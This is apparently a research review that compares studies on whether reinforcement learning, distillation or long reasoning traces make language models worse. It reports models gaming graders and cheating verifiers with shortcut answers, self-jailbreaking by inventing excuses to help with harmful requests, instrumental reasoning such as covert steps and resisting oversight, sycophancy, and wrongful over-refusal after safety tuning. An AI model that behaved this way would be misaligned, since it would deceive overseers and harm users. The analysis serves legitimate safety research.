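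The non-coding settings are a better guide to models' willingness to game a task. Choosing a wrong answer in a multiple-choice question takes almost no skill, and the researchers included settings like this so that weaker models could game them too. The 43% average is much smaller than 301%, but it is harder to attribute to differences in skill.

It is also not always clear what the model should do. If a prompt says that the grader will reward answer B, a model might choose B in an attempt to follow instructions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that some ambiguities may remain, but point out that in most settings at least one model rarely games. They also explicitly told commercial models not to use the exploit. In the sales setting, this brought gaming close to zero, so many of those models may have broken the rules only because nobody had stated them. Gaming fell less in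 the programming settings.

Reinforcement learning doesn't by itself determine how much a model games, either; the details of the training evidently matter a lot. Among the commercial reasoning models, xAI's Grok 4 gamed the most, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 gamed the least. Yet Anthropic has said that Sonnet 3.7 writes code for particular test cases partly because reinforcement learning rewarded it for doing so.

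### Why the OLMo pair matters most

In the three pairs that start from a chat model, the second model differs from the first in its rewards and also writes long reasoning traces, which the first does not. Either difference could cause a rise in gaming.

The OLMo pair comes closer to separating the effects of reinforcement learning from those of reasoning traces. Both models reason at length, because OLMo-3-32B-Think-SFT had already learned from traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Gaming still rose by 32% after further training, which suggests that learning to write traces was not the only cause.

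This was the smallest rise of the four; the next smallest was 56%, for the DeepSeek pair. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the small rise unsurprising, because the first OLMo model was already a kind of reasoning model. That would fit a mixed explanation in which traces cause part of the change and reinforcement learning causes more. But they did not test an OLMo model from before the trace training, so nobody knows whether the traces had raised its gaming at all. (Even if they had, both of the teachers were themselves products of reinforcement learning.)

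Another possible reason for the small rise is that the researchers left out the data entry setting, because the OLMo 3 Think models had not learned to use tools. Data entry is one of the three coding settings, where gaming generally rose the most.

A more serious difficulty is that the training between the two OLMo models included direct preference optimization (DPO) as well as reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. The 32% could be due to DPO, to reinforcement learning or to both. The Allen Institute has released the checkpoint between the two stages, OLMo-3-32B-Think-DPO, and running the same settings on it would help considerably in separating their effects.

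### Training against a checker that accepts shortcuts

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that rewards can teach a model to cheat. It used a benchmark of logic puzzles about trains. The model sees a description of several trains, including which ones go east, and must write a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

An ordinary checker tests whether the model's rule gives every train in the puzzle the right label. But a model can pass without finding a rule by listing the answers: train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west, and so on. To catch this, Helff and colleagues built a stricter checker that renames all the trains and cars and then applies the model's original answer. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming but a list of names does not, so an answer that passes only the ordinary check is a shortcut.

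They gave many models 1,000 of these puzzles. OpenAI does not publish full details of how it trains its GPT models, so the entries for those models are presumptions:

| Model | Trained with RLVR? | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | presumably | 368 |
| GPT-5 | presumably | 4 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | yes | 13 |
| OLMo 3 32B | yes | 0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | yes | 0 |
| Ministral 3 (3B, 8B and 14B) | no | 0 each |
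| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and other chat models | presumably not | 0 each |

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. None of the models without RLVR took one. The Ministral models are particularly relevant because the researchers classify them as reasoning models without RLVR, which makes them roughly equivalent to distilled models. But only about half of the Ministral models' answers were in valid syntax, compared with 98% for OLMo 3 32B, so they had fewer chances to take a shortcut that would count. Two of the three OLMo models also took no shortcuts, despite their RLVR training. The third, OLMo 3.1, had the same kind of training as OLMo 3 32B for longer, which suggests that the amount matters, but the effect was small, with shortcuts in 13 of 1,000 cases.

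The training experiment is much stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues took a single checkpoint, OLMo-3-7B-Think-DPO, which had already been through trace training and DPO, and ran reinforcement learning on it twice using the train puzzles. The two runs differed only in whether the reward came from the ordinary checker or the stricter one.

In the run with the ordinary checker, the model scored about equally well under both checkers for roughly the first 250 steps. Then its score under the ordinary checker kept rising while its score under the stricter one levelled off. After 500 steps the gap was about 3.5 points, where the maximum reward is 10. In the run with the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero.

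Both runs share a parent, so neither the traces nor DPO can explain the difference between them, and the reward caused the cheating. But reinforcement learning does not inevitably lead to cheating, since the second run had just as much reinforcement learning and produced none. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to game its task only when the model can earn the reward by gaming.

The experiment doesn't show that taking shortcuts carries over to other kinds of task, because Helff and colleagues measured shortcuts on the same kind of puzzle they used for training. The eight settings test whether models game tasks that look quite different. Models might do so because they learned to cheat during training and carried this over, or because of the general style of reasoning that reinforcement learning produces, even when cheating was never rewarded. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they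 cannot separate these explanations because they had no access to the frontier models' training environments.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 is less safe than DeepSeek-V3

Supporters of this view can also point to DeepSeek-R1, the best-known product of reinforcement learning for reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that R1 is more prone to give harmful information than the chat model DeepSeek-V3, and that it is good at writing jailbreaks that work on other models, including those with safety training. DeepSeek's own HarmBench results also show R1 to be less safe, scoring nine points below V3 even when its reasoning is hidden.

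As Marjanović and colleagues point out, the final R1 came from a fresh run on DeepSeek-V3-Base, with supervised fine-tuning on the same 800,000 examples as the distilled models and then reinforcement learning. V3 was separately trained as an assistant from the same base model, so this comparison does not show one model before and after training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues treat it as if it did when they describe R1 as trained from V3.

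The gap between the two models therefore combines the effects of the traces, the reinforcement learning and everything that V3 learned as a chat model and R1 did not. The final round of reinforcement learning is unlikely to have caused the loss of safety, since part of its reward was for harmlessness. The same objection applies to the 56% rise in gaming for the DeepSeek pair.

The examples may also have taught R1 an attitude towards its users. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company designed the thinking style in some of the non-reasoning examples so that the model would first work out who the user is and what they need, including needs they haven't stated. A model that copies this habit might try harder to serve someone with a harmful request. This is speculation, but supervised fine-tuning could change a disposition in this way, and a before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute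 the change to reinforcement learning. If DeepSeek released R1-Dev3, the checkpoint between the fine-tuning and the final reinforcement learning, testing it would help settle the matter.

### Refusal across OLMo 3's training stages

If pursuing a score also wears away a model's refusals, the loss should appear between the trace-trained OLMo model and the finished one. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* provides the numbers for twelve checkpoints of the 7B model. Latif, Dailey and their co-authors gave each one harmful requests from two benchmarks, 436 from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether the final answer gave substantive help. SORRY-Bench also has its own judge, which applies a different standard and finds compliance more often. The figures are percentages of unsafe answers:

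| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 | 55.4 |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2 | 18.2 | 46.3 |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 15.3 | 34.6 |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0 | 4.8 | 14.2 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 | 24.9 |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 9.8 | 24.1 |
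| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1 | 39.2 | 44.1 |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7 | 32.8 | 47.3 |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3 | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| RL-Zero, general | 55.7 | 59.3 | 89.0 |
| RL-Zero, mix | 20.2 | 25.8 | 37.2 |

The Think models reason at length, and the Instruct models are ordinary chat models. The RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning.

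The unsafe rate changed very little between the trace-trained Think model and the finished one. It fell by 1.3 points on SORRY-Bench (about 6 of 436 requests) and rose by 1.5 points on AILuminate (about 18 of 1,200). Scoring with SORRY-Bench's own judge showed almost no difference. Changes this small are hard to tell from noise. A second run of the Instruct model from the supervised stage, with the same settings, gave rates 0.9 and 0.6 points higher than the first.

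This small net change is the result of two larger changes that nearly cancel. DPO made the Think model less safe on all three measures, and reinforcement learning then made it safer again. Compared with the DPO checkpoint it started from, the reinforcement-learned model's unsafe rate was 4.6 points lower on SORRY-Bench and 2.9 lower on AILuminate, which is the opposite of what the view predicts for refusal. This also makes the 32% rise in gaming harder to interpret, because DPO and reinforcement learning might have had opposite effects there too. DPO could have raised gaming by more than the total rise, and reinforcement learning could then have lowered it.

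Comparing the Think and Instruct branches is less useful. The finished Think model gave unsafe answers more often than the Instruct model, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. But both models had reinforcement learning, and the two branches used different data and objectives at every stage. The Think model also reasons at length before it answers a harmful request. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), a study of how language models choose between gambles, notes that supervised fine-tuning for the Instruct model started from the Think model, which had already been trained on traces. The lower rates of unsafe answers after that fine-tuning therefore suggest that further fine-tuning on ordinary assistant data can restore refusals in a model that has learned from traces.

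Of the models here, the RL-Zero models come closest to reinforcement learning without traces, and their results vary widely. On SORRY-Bench, the model trained on general tasks was 16.7 points less safe than the base, while the one trained to follow instructions was 28.7 points safer. The mathematics model, which is the most relevant to RLVR as most people practise it, was 3.9 points safer on SORRY-Bench and 3.8 points less safe on AILuminate. Reinforcement learning therefore has no single effect on refusal that holds for every reward.

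The base model is also an awkward starting point because it had never learned to be an assistant, and the researchers gave it a plain text prompt instead of the chat format they used for the later models. As with any base model, some of its safe answers may have been rambling rather than refusals, so an RL-Zero model could look less safe just because it had become more coherent. It could also look safer because it had learned a narrow kind of response that doesn't suit the request.

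The trace-trained model was much safer than the base, despite the evidence that traces weaken refusal. Its training data presumably also included examples of declining harmful requests, since traces about mathematics alone could hardly have taught it to do so. OLMo 3 is therefore a poor test of what traces do by themselves, but a better one of what reinforcement learning adds afterwards, which seems to do little or no harm to refusal.

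### Self-preservation, flattery and gambling

Reinforcement learning might also strengthen a model's disposition to reason instrumentally. Philosophers and computer scientists have long argued that a capable agent with almost any goal has reasons to avoid shutdown, gather resources and resist oversight, because these help it reach the goal. They call this instrumental convergence. If training with rewards makes a model more goal-directed, the model should express such reasoning more often.

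Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on the OLMo 3 Think models with 76 scenarios. In one, for example, the model must organise a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and the prompt asks about steps that humans might not notice. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental. The results at the end of each stage were:

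| Stage | OLMo 3 7B Think | OLMo 3 32B Think |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 35.5% |
| DPO | 38.2% | not tested |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 22.4% |

In the 7B model, 13 scenarios stopped producing an instrumental response between the first stage and the last, and only 3 started to. In the 32B model the figures were 17 and 7, which is weaker evidence in the same direction. As with refusal, DPO made the results worse, and the finished model did better than the DPO checkpoint.

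This counts against the broader view that any reward for outcomes makes a model more power-seeking. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct mathematics or code provide little incentive for power-seeking, and may simply narrow the range of a model's outputs.

The size of the fall is uncertain, though. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of the responses across all checkpoints tested. The researchers also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, whereas the OLMo 3 safety tests allowed the Think models up to 12,000. Reasoning models often think for much longer than 1,024 tokens, so in some cases the judge may have seen only the beginning of a trace and no decision. If the finished model takes longer to reach its plan, the cutoff would make it look less instrumental than it is.

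Sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user who is wrong, is also often blamed on rewards, in this case for human approval. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured it in 13 checkpoints from OLMo 2, Tülu 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. None is a reasoning model, so the study can't compare the effects of traces and rewards, but it can show whether sycophancy can arise without reinforcement learning.

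The researchers used multiple-choice questions and separated how strongly a claim influences a model from how sure the model was to begin with. They define the gap as the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one, in log-probability. The influence of a claim is then

$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. A more confident model will therefore switch less often, even if the claim influences it just as much. Counting changed answers does not separate confidence from influence, which may be one reason earlier studies disagree about when sycophancy appears.

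Yao and colleagues found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable source. Dropping an answer when the user only objects ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right") was largely absent from the base models but present in every later checkpoint. Some of those checkpoints had been through only supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning is not necessary for either behaviour. For OLMo 3 itself, Yao and colleagues cite Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who found that an internal direction linked to sycophancy appeared very early in pretraining and remained unchanged in the post-trained model.

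The evidence on risky choices also suggests that the change comes from a stage before reinforcement learning. Ge and colleagues asked models to choose between gambles, such as an 80% chance of 5,000 or a certain 3,500. Reasoning models usually took the option with the higher expected payoff, which in this example is the gamble, worth 4,000 on average. Chat models were less consistent and often chose differently after small changes, such as swapping the order of the options.

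Ge and colleagues fitted four numbers to OLMo 3's choices at each training stage. These describe its attitudes to risk, its weighting of small probabilities, and how consistently it picks the better option among gains and among losses. The three 32B Think checkpoints had identical values when the prompt stated the odds. The 7B Think checkpoints were also very similar. Ge and colleagues saw no systematic effect of DPO or reinforcement learning, and suggest that supervised fine-tuning is the main source of the difference between reasoning and chat models.

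That seems right when the odds are stated, but less so when the model had to infer them from a list of past payoffs. In this version, the 7B Think model's consistency on gains rose from 22 after supervised fine-tuning to 1,000 after DPO, the highest value the fit allowed, and stayed there after reinforcement learning. So DPO may have mattered after all. However, the test uses only three basic pairs of gambles, and the fitted numbers can be unstable. And since the Instruct model started from the trace-trained Think model, the contrast between the two might come less from what the traces taught the Think model than from what later fine-tuning changed in the Instruct model.

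## The case that long thinking causes the change, however it was trained

A third explanation is that the training method hardly matters. Trace training and reinforcement learning both produce a model that thinks at length before it answers, and both mostly use mathematics and code, with few or no examples of how to handle harmful requests. On this view, either the long thinking or the lack of safety examples causes the damage. Distilled and RL-trained models should then change in much the same way, so comparing them would not reveal the cause.

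A model might refuse less because it thinks at length or because its training lacked certain examples, and these explanations can be tested separately. If long thinking is the cause, switching it off should make the model refuse more. If the missing examples are the cause, training on a few of them should restore refusals even when the model still thinks at length. So far, the evidence for the missing examples is stronger.

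### Models that talk themselves into helping

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) compared nine reasoning models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters with ordinary models from the same families. Five of the nine were trained on reasoning traces, two with reinforcement learning and one with both; the ninth model's training method is unknown. Their training covered subjects such as mathematics, science and code. Each model received the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, and GPT-5 judged the final answers.

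The attack success rate was under 5% for the ordinary models and 60% to 95% for the reasoning models. The rate was high however developers had trained the reasoning models, as we would expect if long thinking causes the change. The evidence on reinforcement learning is limited, though, because one of the two RL examples, Nvidia's Nemotron, started from a distilled model.

The traces often followed a pattern that Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking. The model identifies a request as harmful, then supplies an excuse that the user never gave, such as that the user is a researcher, the scenario is fictional, or the law makes an exception. In more than 85% of these cases, the trace had correctly identified the request as harmful. When asked directly whether the requests were safe, the reasoning models called 95% to 99% of them unsafe.

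The models could therefore still recognize what was harmful, although they may have become less likely to act on it. They also don't seem to have copied their excuses from the training data, since Yong and Bach found none of the common phrases, such as "maybe the user", in the only 1,000 traces used to train the s1.1 models.

Two features of the test make the 60% to 95% range hard to interpret. The first is its lenient standard for success. GPT-5 scored answers from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as a success. A score of 2 can mean a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail, or vague general guidance, so many of the successes may have been nearly useless to an attacker. Ren and colleagues used a much stricter standard.

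The other is that Yong and Bach fixed the thinking at 500 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. With more tokens, some models might have refused, while others might have produced more justifications for complying. The damage appeared even with fairly short thinking, which counts somewhat against the view that long thinking causes it.

Self-jailbreaking also accounts for only 20% to 60% of the successful attacks. The detector, again GPT-5, had 94% precision and 93% recall against human labels on 250 traces, so excuses it missed probably don't explain the rest.

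Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, independently described the same behaviour and found it much more often. They attribute nearly 80% of the unsafe responses they analysed to it, and 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's. But they define it more broadly. In their largest category, which covers more than half the cases in every model, the reasoning treats a warning as enough and the model answers anyway. The mix of categories was almost the same in R1 (57% warnings) and R1-Distill-Llama-70B (59%), although only R1 had been through reinforcement learning. That fits the view that long thinking causes the change, but both models had learned from the same 800,000 examples, which could also explain the similarity.

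### A shift towards compliance before any thinking

Yong and Bach also looked inside s1.1-7B, a model made by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 1,000 traces. They first gave the Qwen model pairs of opposite instructions, such as always to help and always to decline, and recorded its internal activations as it responded. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction for compliance in each layer. A model's compliance score in layer $l$ is then

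$$\frac{\langle h_l, v_l \rangle}{\lVert V \rVert}$$

where $h_l$ is the model's activation, $v_l$ is the compliance direction in that layer, and $V$ joins the directions from all layers. They built a second direction, for perceived harmfulness, in the same way.

On the StrongREJECT requests, the Qwen model had a strongly negative compliance score and s1.1-7B a strongly positive one. Yong and Bach measured these scores at the last token of the prompt, before s1.1-7B had written any of its trace. Training had therefore already made s1.1-7B more inclined to comply, and thinking about the particular request could not have caused that shift.

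The excuses still seem to have some additional effect. Whenever GPT-5 flagged a sentence as self-jailbreaking, the researchers had the model rewrite it until the new version passed. Across 102 cases, the original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9, while the replacements changed these scores by −0.2 and +0.1, respectively. This is good evidence that the excuses change the model's internal state, although the researchers did not measure whether replacing a sentence changed the final answer.

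In another test, the researchers artificially raised perceived harmfulness just after an excuse, and the model refused more often. They also attached s1.1-7B's excuses to the original requests and gave the combined prompts to other models. The excuses also got past the safety training of the Qwen parent. So the parent was already vulnerable to this kind of text, and one effect of the training may be that s1.1-7B now writes it for itself.

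### Repair with 50 safety examples

Yong and Bach then retrained s1.1-7B from its parent with 50 extra examples, in which a model reasons about a safety policy before responding. This lowered the attack success rate from 80.2% to 4.9%. The same method lowered a Llama model's rate from 81.7% to 8.1%. Accuracy on mathematics and science questions did not fall. Jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak worked more often on the retrained s1.1-7B, succeeding 19.7% of the time, but this was still far below the original model's 90.7%.

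The repaired model still thinks before answering. It also still self-jailbreaks, making excuses in about 37% of its safe responses, but it refuses anyway. So neither thinking nor self-jailbreaking is enough to make a model comply. The model's general inclination to comply changed instead, since its compliance score fell.

This makes the lack of safety examples a more plausible cause than the thinking. It isn't proof, because a repair can work without reversing whatever caused the problem. The 50 examples might have taught the model to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the full set of 1,000 examples from which Yong and Bach drew their 50. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 86.9% to 41.0%, but wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.0% to 45.5%. Training on only 50 examples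 may cause far fewer wrongful refusals, but checking this requires testing the model on harmless requests.

### Switching the thinking off

The most direct way to test the effect of thinking is to switch it on and off in the same model. Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow this because their developers trained them to respond both with and without thinking. The weights are the same in both conditions, so differences in parent model, training data or rewards cannot explain a change in behavior.

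*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* describes such a test at four model sizes, with 1,636 harmful requests from AILuminate and SORRY-Bench. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers. The last column uses SORRY-Bench's own judge, on that benchmark's requests only:

| Qwen3 size | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on | Change in points | Change if an unsafe trace also counts | SORRY-Bench's own judge, off to on |
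|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | +5.7 | +10.0 | 68.8% to 82.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.1 | +13.4 | 50.6% to 72.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | +2.5 | +6.5 | 31.3% to 53.2% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 | +5.2 | 37.1% to 58.6% |

In a paired test, which compares the two modes request by request, the rise in unsafe answers was significant for the three smaller models but not quite for the 8B model ($p = 0.0535$).

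By the Haiku judge's count, these effects are about as large as those of DPO and reinforcement learning in the OLMo 3 Think models. They are far smaller than the effects of trace training, which reached 30 points in Ren and colleagues' experiment and more in the Qwen-based models that Zhao and colleagues tested. This comparison is rough because the models and judges differ. But if thinking at the time of the request were the main problem, switching it off should make a much bigger difference than 2 to 9 points.

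The switch may understate the effect, because Qwen3 still does some reasoning with thinking off, so the test compares more thinking with less. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens on AIME 2024 problems with thinking off, compared with 11,394 with it on. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) likewise describes the non-thinking mode as a softened form of thinking. It is unclear how much Qwen3 still reasons in this mode when answering harmful requests, which usually need no long calculation.

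The direction of the effect isn't settled either. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *SafeRBench* that thinking makes mid-sized models safer and larger ones more dangerous. Their benchmark scores ten features of a response, including how much of the trace flags a problem or steers towards something safe, so it can reward a model for cautious thinking as well as for a safe answer.

### What the judge reads, and what it never gets to read

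In the Qwen3 test, counting a response as unsafe if either the trace or the answer is harmful raises the effect at 8B from 1.7 points to 5.2. Part of the increase is built into this way of counting, because there is no trace to judge with thinking off, and turning it on adds a second text that could be harmful.

Whether that extra failure matters depends on who can see the trace. Anyone who downloads an open model can read its traces, so a refusal after a harmful trace does little good. The answer alone is the better measure if a company hides the traces. It is also better for comparing a reasoning model with its ordinary parent, because both produce an answer.

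The choice of judge matters even more. With SORRY-Bench's own judge, the increases were 14 to 22 points, several times the Haiku figures. This judge applies a different standard, and the researchers may also have given it different text. For more than half of the rewording styles in a related test, they gave it the raw response. If the raw response included the trace here too, part of the gap comes from the trace rather than the answer.

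Evaluators must also decide how to count responses in which a reasoning model runs out of tokens while it is still thinking. This was rare with Qwen3, which gave an answer in at least 98% of responses. But VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-3B, answered only 765 of the 1,200 AILuminate requests. Of those answers, 140 were unsafe, which is 18.3% of the answers but only 11.7% of the requests. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 15.5%, so reasoning training appears to reduce safety if only answers are counted, but to improve it if all requests are. The lower figure isn't evidence of safety, because an unfinished response isn't a refusal.

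### How much the thinking decides

Ri and colleagues provide the main evidence against the idea that models reason their way out of refusing. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would eventually refuse from the hidden state at the first token of the trace. Its balanced accuracy was 76% to 88% (chance is 50%) across Qwen3-8B, OLMo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The first token alone predicted refusal poorly, so the information must come mostly from how the model had processed the prompt.

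A prediction like this doesn't prove that the decision is final, because some requests are easy to classify however a model thinks about them, so Ri and colleagues also cut traces short and sampled new endings. After the first 20% of a trace, the new endings mostly agreed on whether to refuse. This resembles what Yamaguchi and colleagues found in the distilled Llama-8B.

They also tested how much switching between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance within a trace affects the final answer. Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a switch, and 71% to 92% of the switches had no significant effect. Many of the excuses that Yong and Bach detected might therefore rationalise a choice the model had effectively already made. But when a switch did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the answer in the same direction as the text, so some excuses probably do change the outcome.

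Finally, Ri and colleagues compared responses with and without thinking, sampling 32 of each for every prompt. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where it changed, thinking tended to make three of the models more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. Long thinking therefore does not always weaken refusal. What a model has learned about safety before it starts thinking seems to matter more than the thinking itself.

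### Factual errors and the limits of subtraction

Reasoning models might also guess more because they think for longer. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, tested this with two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA, which the models had to answer from memory. They sorted reasoning models by training method and compared each with a non-reasoning counterpart. These are the percentages of correct answers, before and after:

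| Reasoning model | Training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RL only | 4.9 to 1.8 | 45.4 to 15.5 |
| DeepMath-Zero (7B) | RL only | 5.3 to 5.9 | 54.5 to 34.4 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL only | 9.7 to 5.9 | 64.1 to 58.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | traces only | 5.1 to 5.2 | 64.3 to 58.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | traces only | 9.7 to 7.4 | 64.1 to 63.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | traces only | 7.2 to 3.9 | 63.2 to 47.2 |
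| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | traces only | 21.9 to 16.9 | 74.1 to 75.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | traces only | 7.8 to 5.2 | 60.6 to 62.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | traces, then RL | 23.8 to 28.5 | 76.8 to 79.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | traces, then RL | 5.8 to 6.7 | 61.1 to 65.1 |
| GLM-4-Z1-9B | traces, then RL | 3.5 to 4.5 | 48.2 to 50.6 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | traces, then RL | 8.4 to 9.0 | 68.1 to 70.8 |

Averaged over the two sets, accuracy fell in every model trained by one method and rose in every model trained by both. All twelve models think at length, so long thinking can't fully explain the losses.

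The case for the full pipeline is weaker than it looks in the table. DeepSeek-R1 is compared with DeepSeek-V3, which is not its parent. The Qwen3-32B comparison is another test of turning thinking on and off, since both scores come from the same weights. It suggests that thinking can help a model recall facts, though thinking also makes smaller Qwen3 models less safe.

Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of guessing, because a model that admits it doesn't know gets no more credit than one that invents an answer. A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is inventing more answers. Some of the errors weren't answers at all. In 15% to 18% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong responses, the model repeated itself, in some cases until it reached its length limit.

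If the pattern is real, it creates a serious problem for the simple subtraction, which assumes that each method has one effect. Let $D$ now be factual accuracy. The effects of traces and reinforcement learning add up only if

$$I = D(\text{both}) - D(\text{traces}) - D(\text{RL}) + D(\text{parent})$$

is zero. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a parent answers 60% of questions correctly, the trace-trained model 56%, the RL-trained model 54% and a model trained both ways 63%. Adding the two losses predicts 50% for the last model, so $I$ is +13 points. Reinforcement learning costs 6 points when it starts from the parent but gains 7 when it follows trace training. A researcher who compared only the first three models would conclude that reinforcement learning harms accuracy, which would be the wrong advice for a developer who plans to use both.

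Yao and colleagues' results can't establish how large $I$ is, because the models trained with both reinforcement learning and traces come from different families or sizes than those trained with only one, and the researchers didn't control the data or the amount of training. The closest comparison is between DAPO-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which were both trained from Qwen2.5-32B. DAPO-Qwen-32B, trained with reinforcement learning, scored 3.8 points lower than its parent on SimpleQA and 5.6 lower on TriviaQA. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trained on traces, scored 2.3 and 1.1 points lower. The study has no model trained both ways from that parent.

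## Whether the compared models share a starting point

Comparing a trained model's score with a baseline's isolates the effect of a training run only if the baseline is the checkpoint the run started from. Many published comparisons use a different baseline, usually the ordinary chat model of the same family and size, which is easy to find and seems like a natural choice. Some reasoning models were trained from that chat model, but most of DeepSeek's distilled models were not, and some well-known small models trained with reinforcement learning started from a distilled model. Using the wrong baseline can make an increase look like a decrease, or make a change that happened before reinforcement learning look like an effect of it.

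### An audit of three training routes

The broadest comparison of training methods comes from Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* They compared reasoning models with chat models on six dimensions:

- Safety: harmful requests from a dataset called HADES.
- Toxicity: 1,200 toxic passages that the model must continue. An automatic scorer, the Perspective API, rates the result.
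- Stereotyping: about 3,460 prompts with statements such as "Rich people are smelly", which the model must agree or disagree with. A language model judges the responses.
- Machine ethics: short and long stories about everyday conduct, which the model must call "wrong" or "not wrong".
- Privacy: prompts that contain personal details of five people and then ask for one of them.
- Robustness: news questions from 2023, and from late 2025, after the models' training data ends.

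Kini and colleagues sorted the reasoning models by training route. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) group consists of the s1.1 models. The GRPO group consists mainly of DeepScaleR-1.5B and two versions of Qwen3-4B, and the distillation group of four of DeepSeek's R1-Distill models. These are the group averages, in percent (toxicity is an average score out of 100):

| Measure | Chat models | SFT | GRPO | Distillation |
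|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Toxicity, instructions forbid it | 13.5 | 40.9 | 20.9 | 13.8 |
| Stereotyping, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Stereotyping, untargeted jailbreak | 1.8 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| Short ethics questions, accuracy | 59.1 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| Short ethics questions, refusals | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
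| Late-2025 news questions, refusals | 24.5 | 77.4 | 16.7 | 8.2 |
| Personal details leaked after three examples of refusing | 22.4 | 82.7 | 14.0 | 5.1 |

The untargeted jailbreak tells the model that it needn't follow any content policy but doesn't name a group to insult. Kini and colleagues conclude that SFT does the most damage, that GRPO amplifies stereotypes the most, and that distilled models stay closer to the chat models on some measures.

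The table omits safety because the audit tested only the distilled models on it. The audit's most alarming result, a fall in the safety score from 80% to 20%, therefore can't help separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of reasoning traces.

The averages are misleading even before we look at where the models came from. The toxicity average of 17.7 pools five chat models whose scores run from 8.1 to 32.6. The GRPO models happen to be paired with two of the least toxic, while the SFT group includes models paired with the two most toxic. If we compare each reasoning model with its own listed baseline, SFT is no longer the worst, because toxicity rises by an average of 21.7 points for GRPO, 18.0 for SFT and 0.3 for distillation.

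### The distilled model inside the GRPO group

Luo, Tan and colleagues made DeepScaleR-1.5B by running reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Kini and colleagues also tested a model trained on code, Agentica's *DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview*, whose model card lists the same parent. So R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the four models in the distillation group, is also the parent of two models that Kini and colleagues use as evidence about GRPO.

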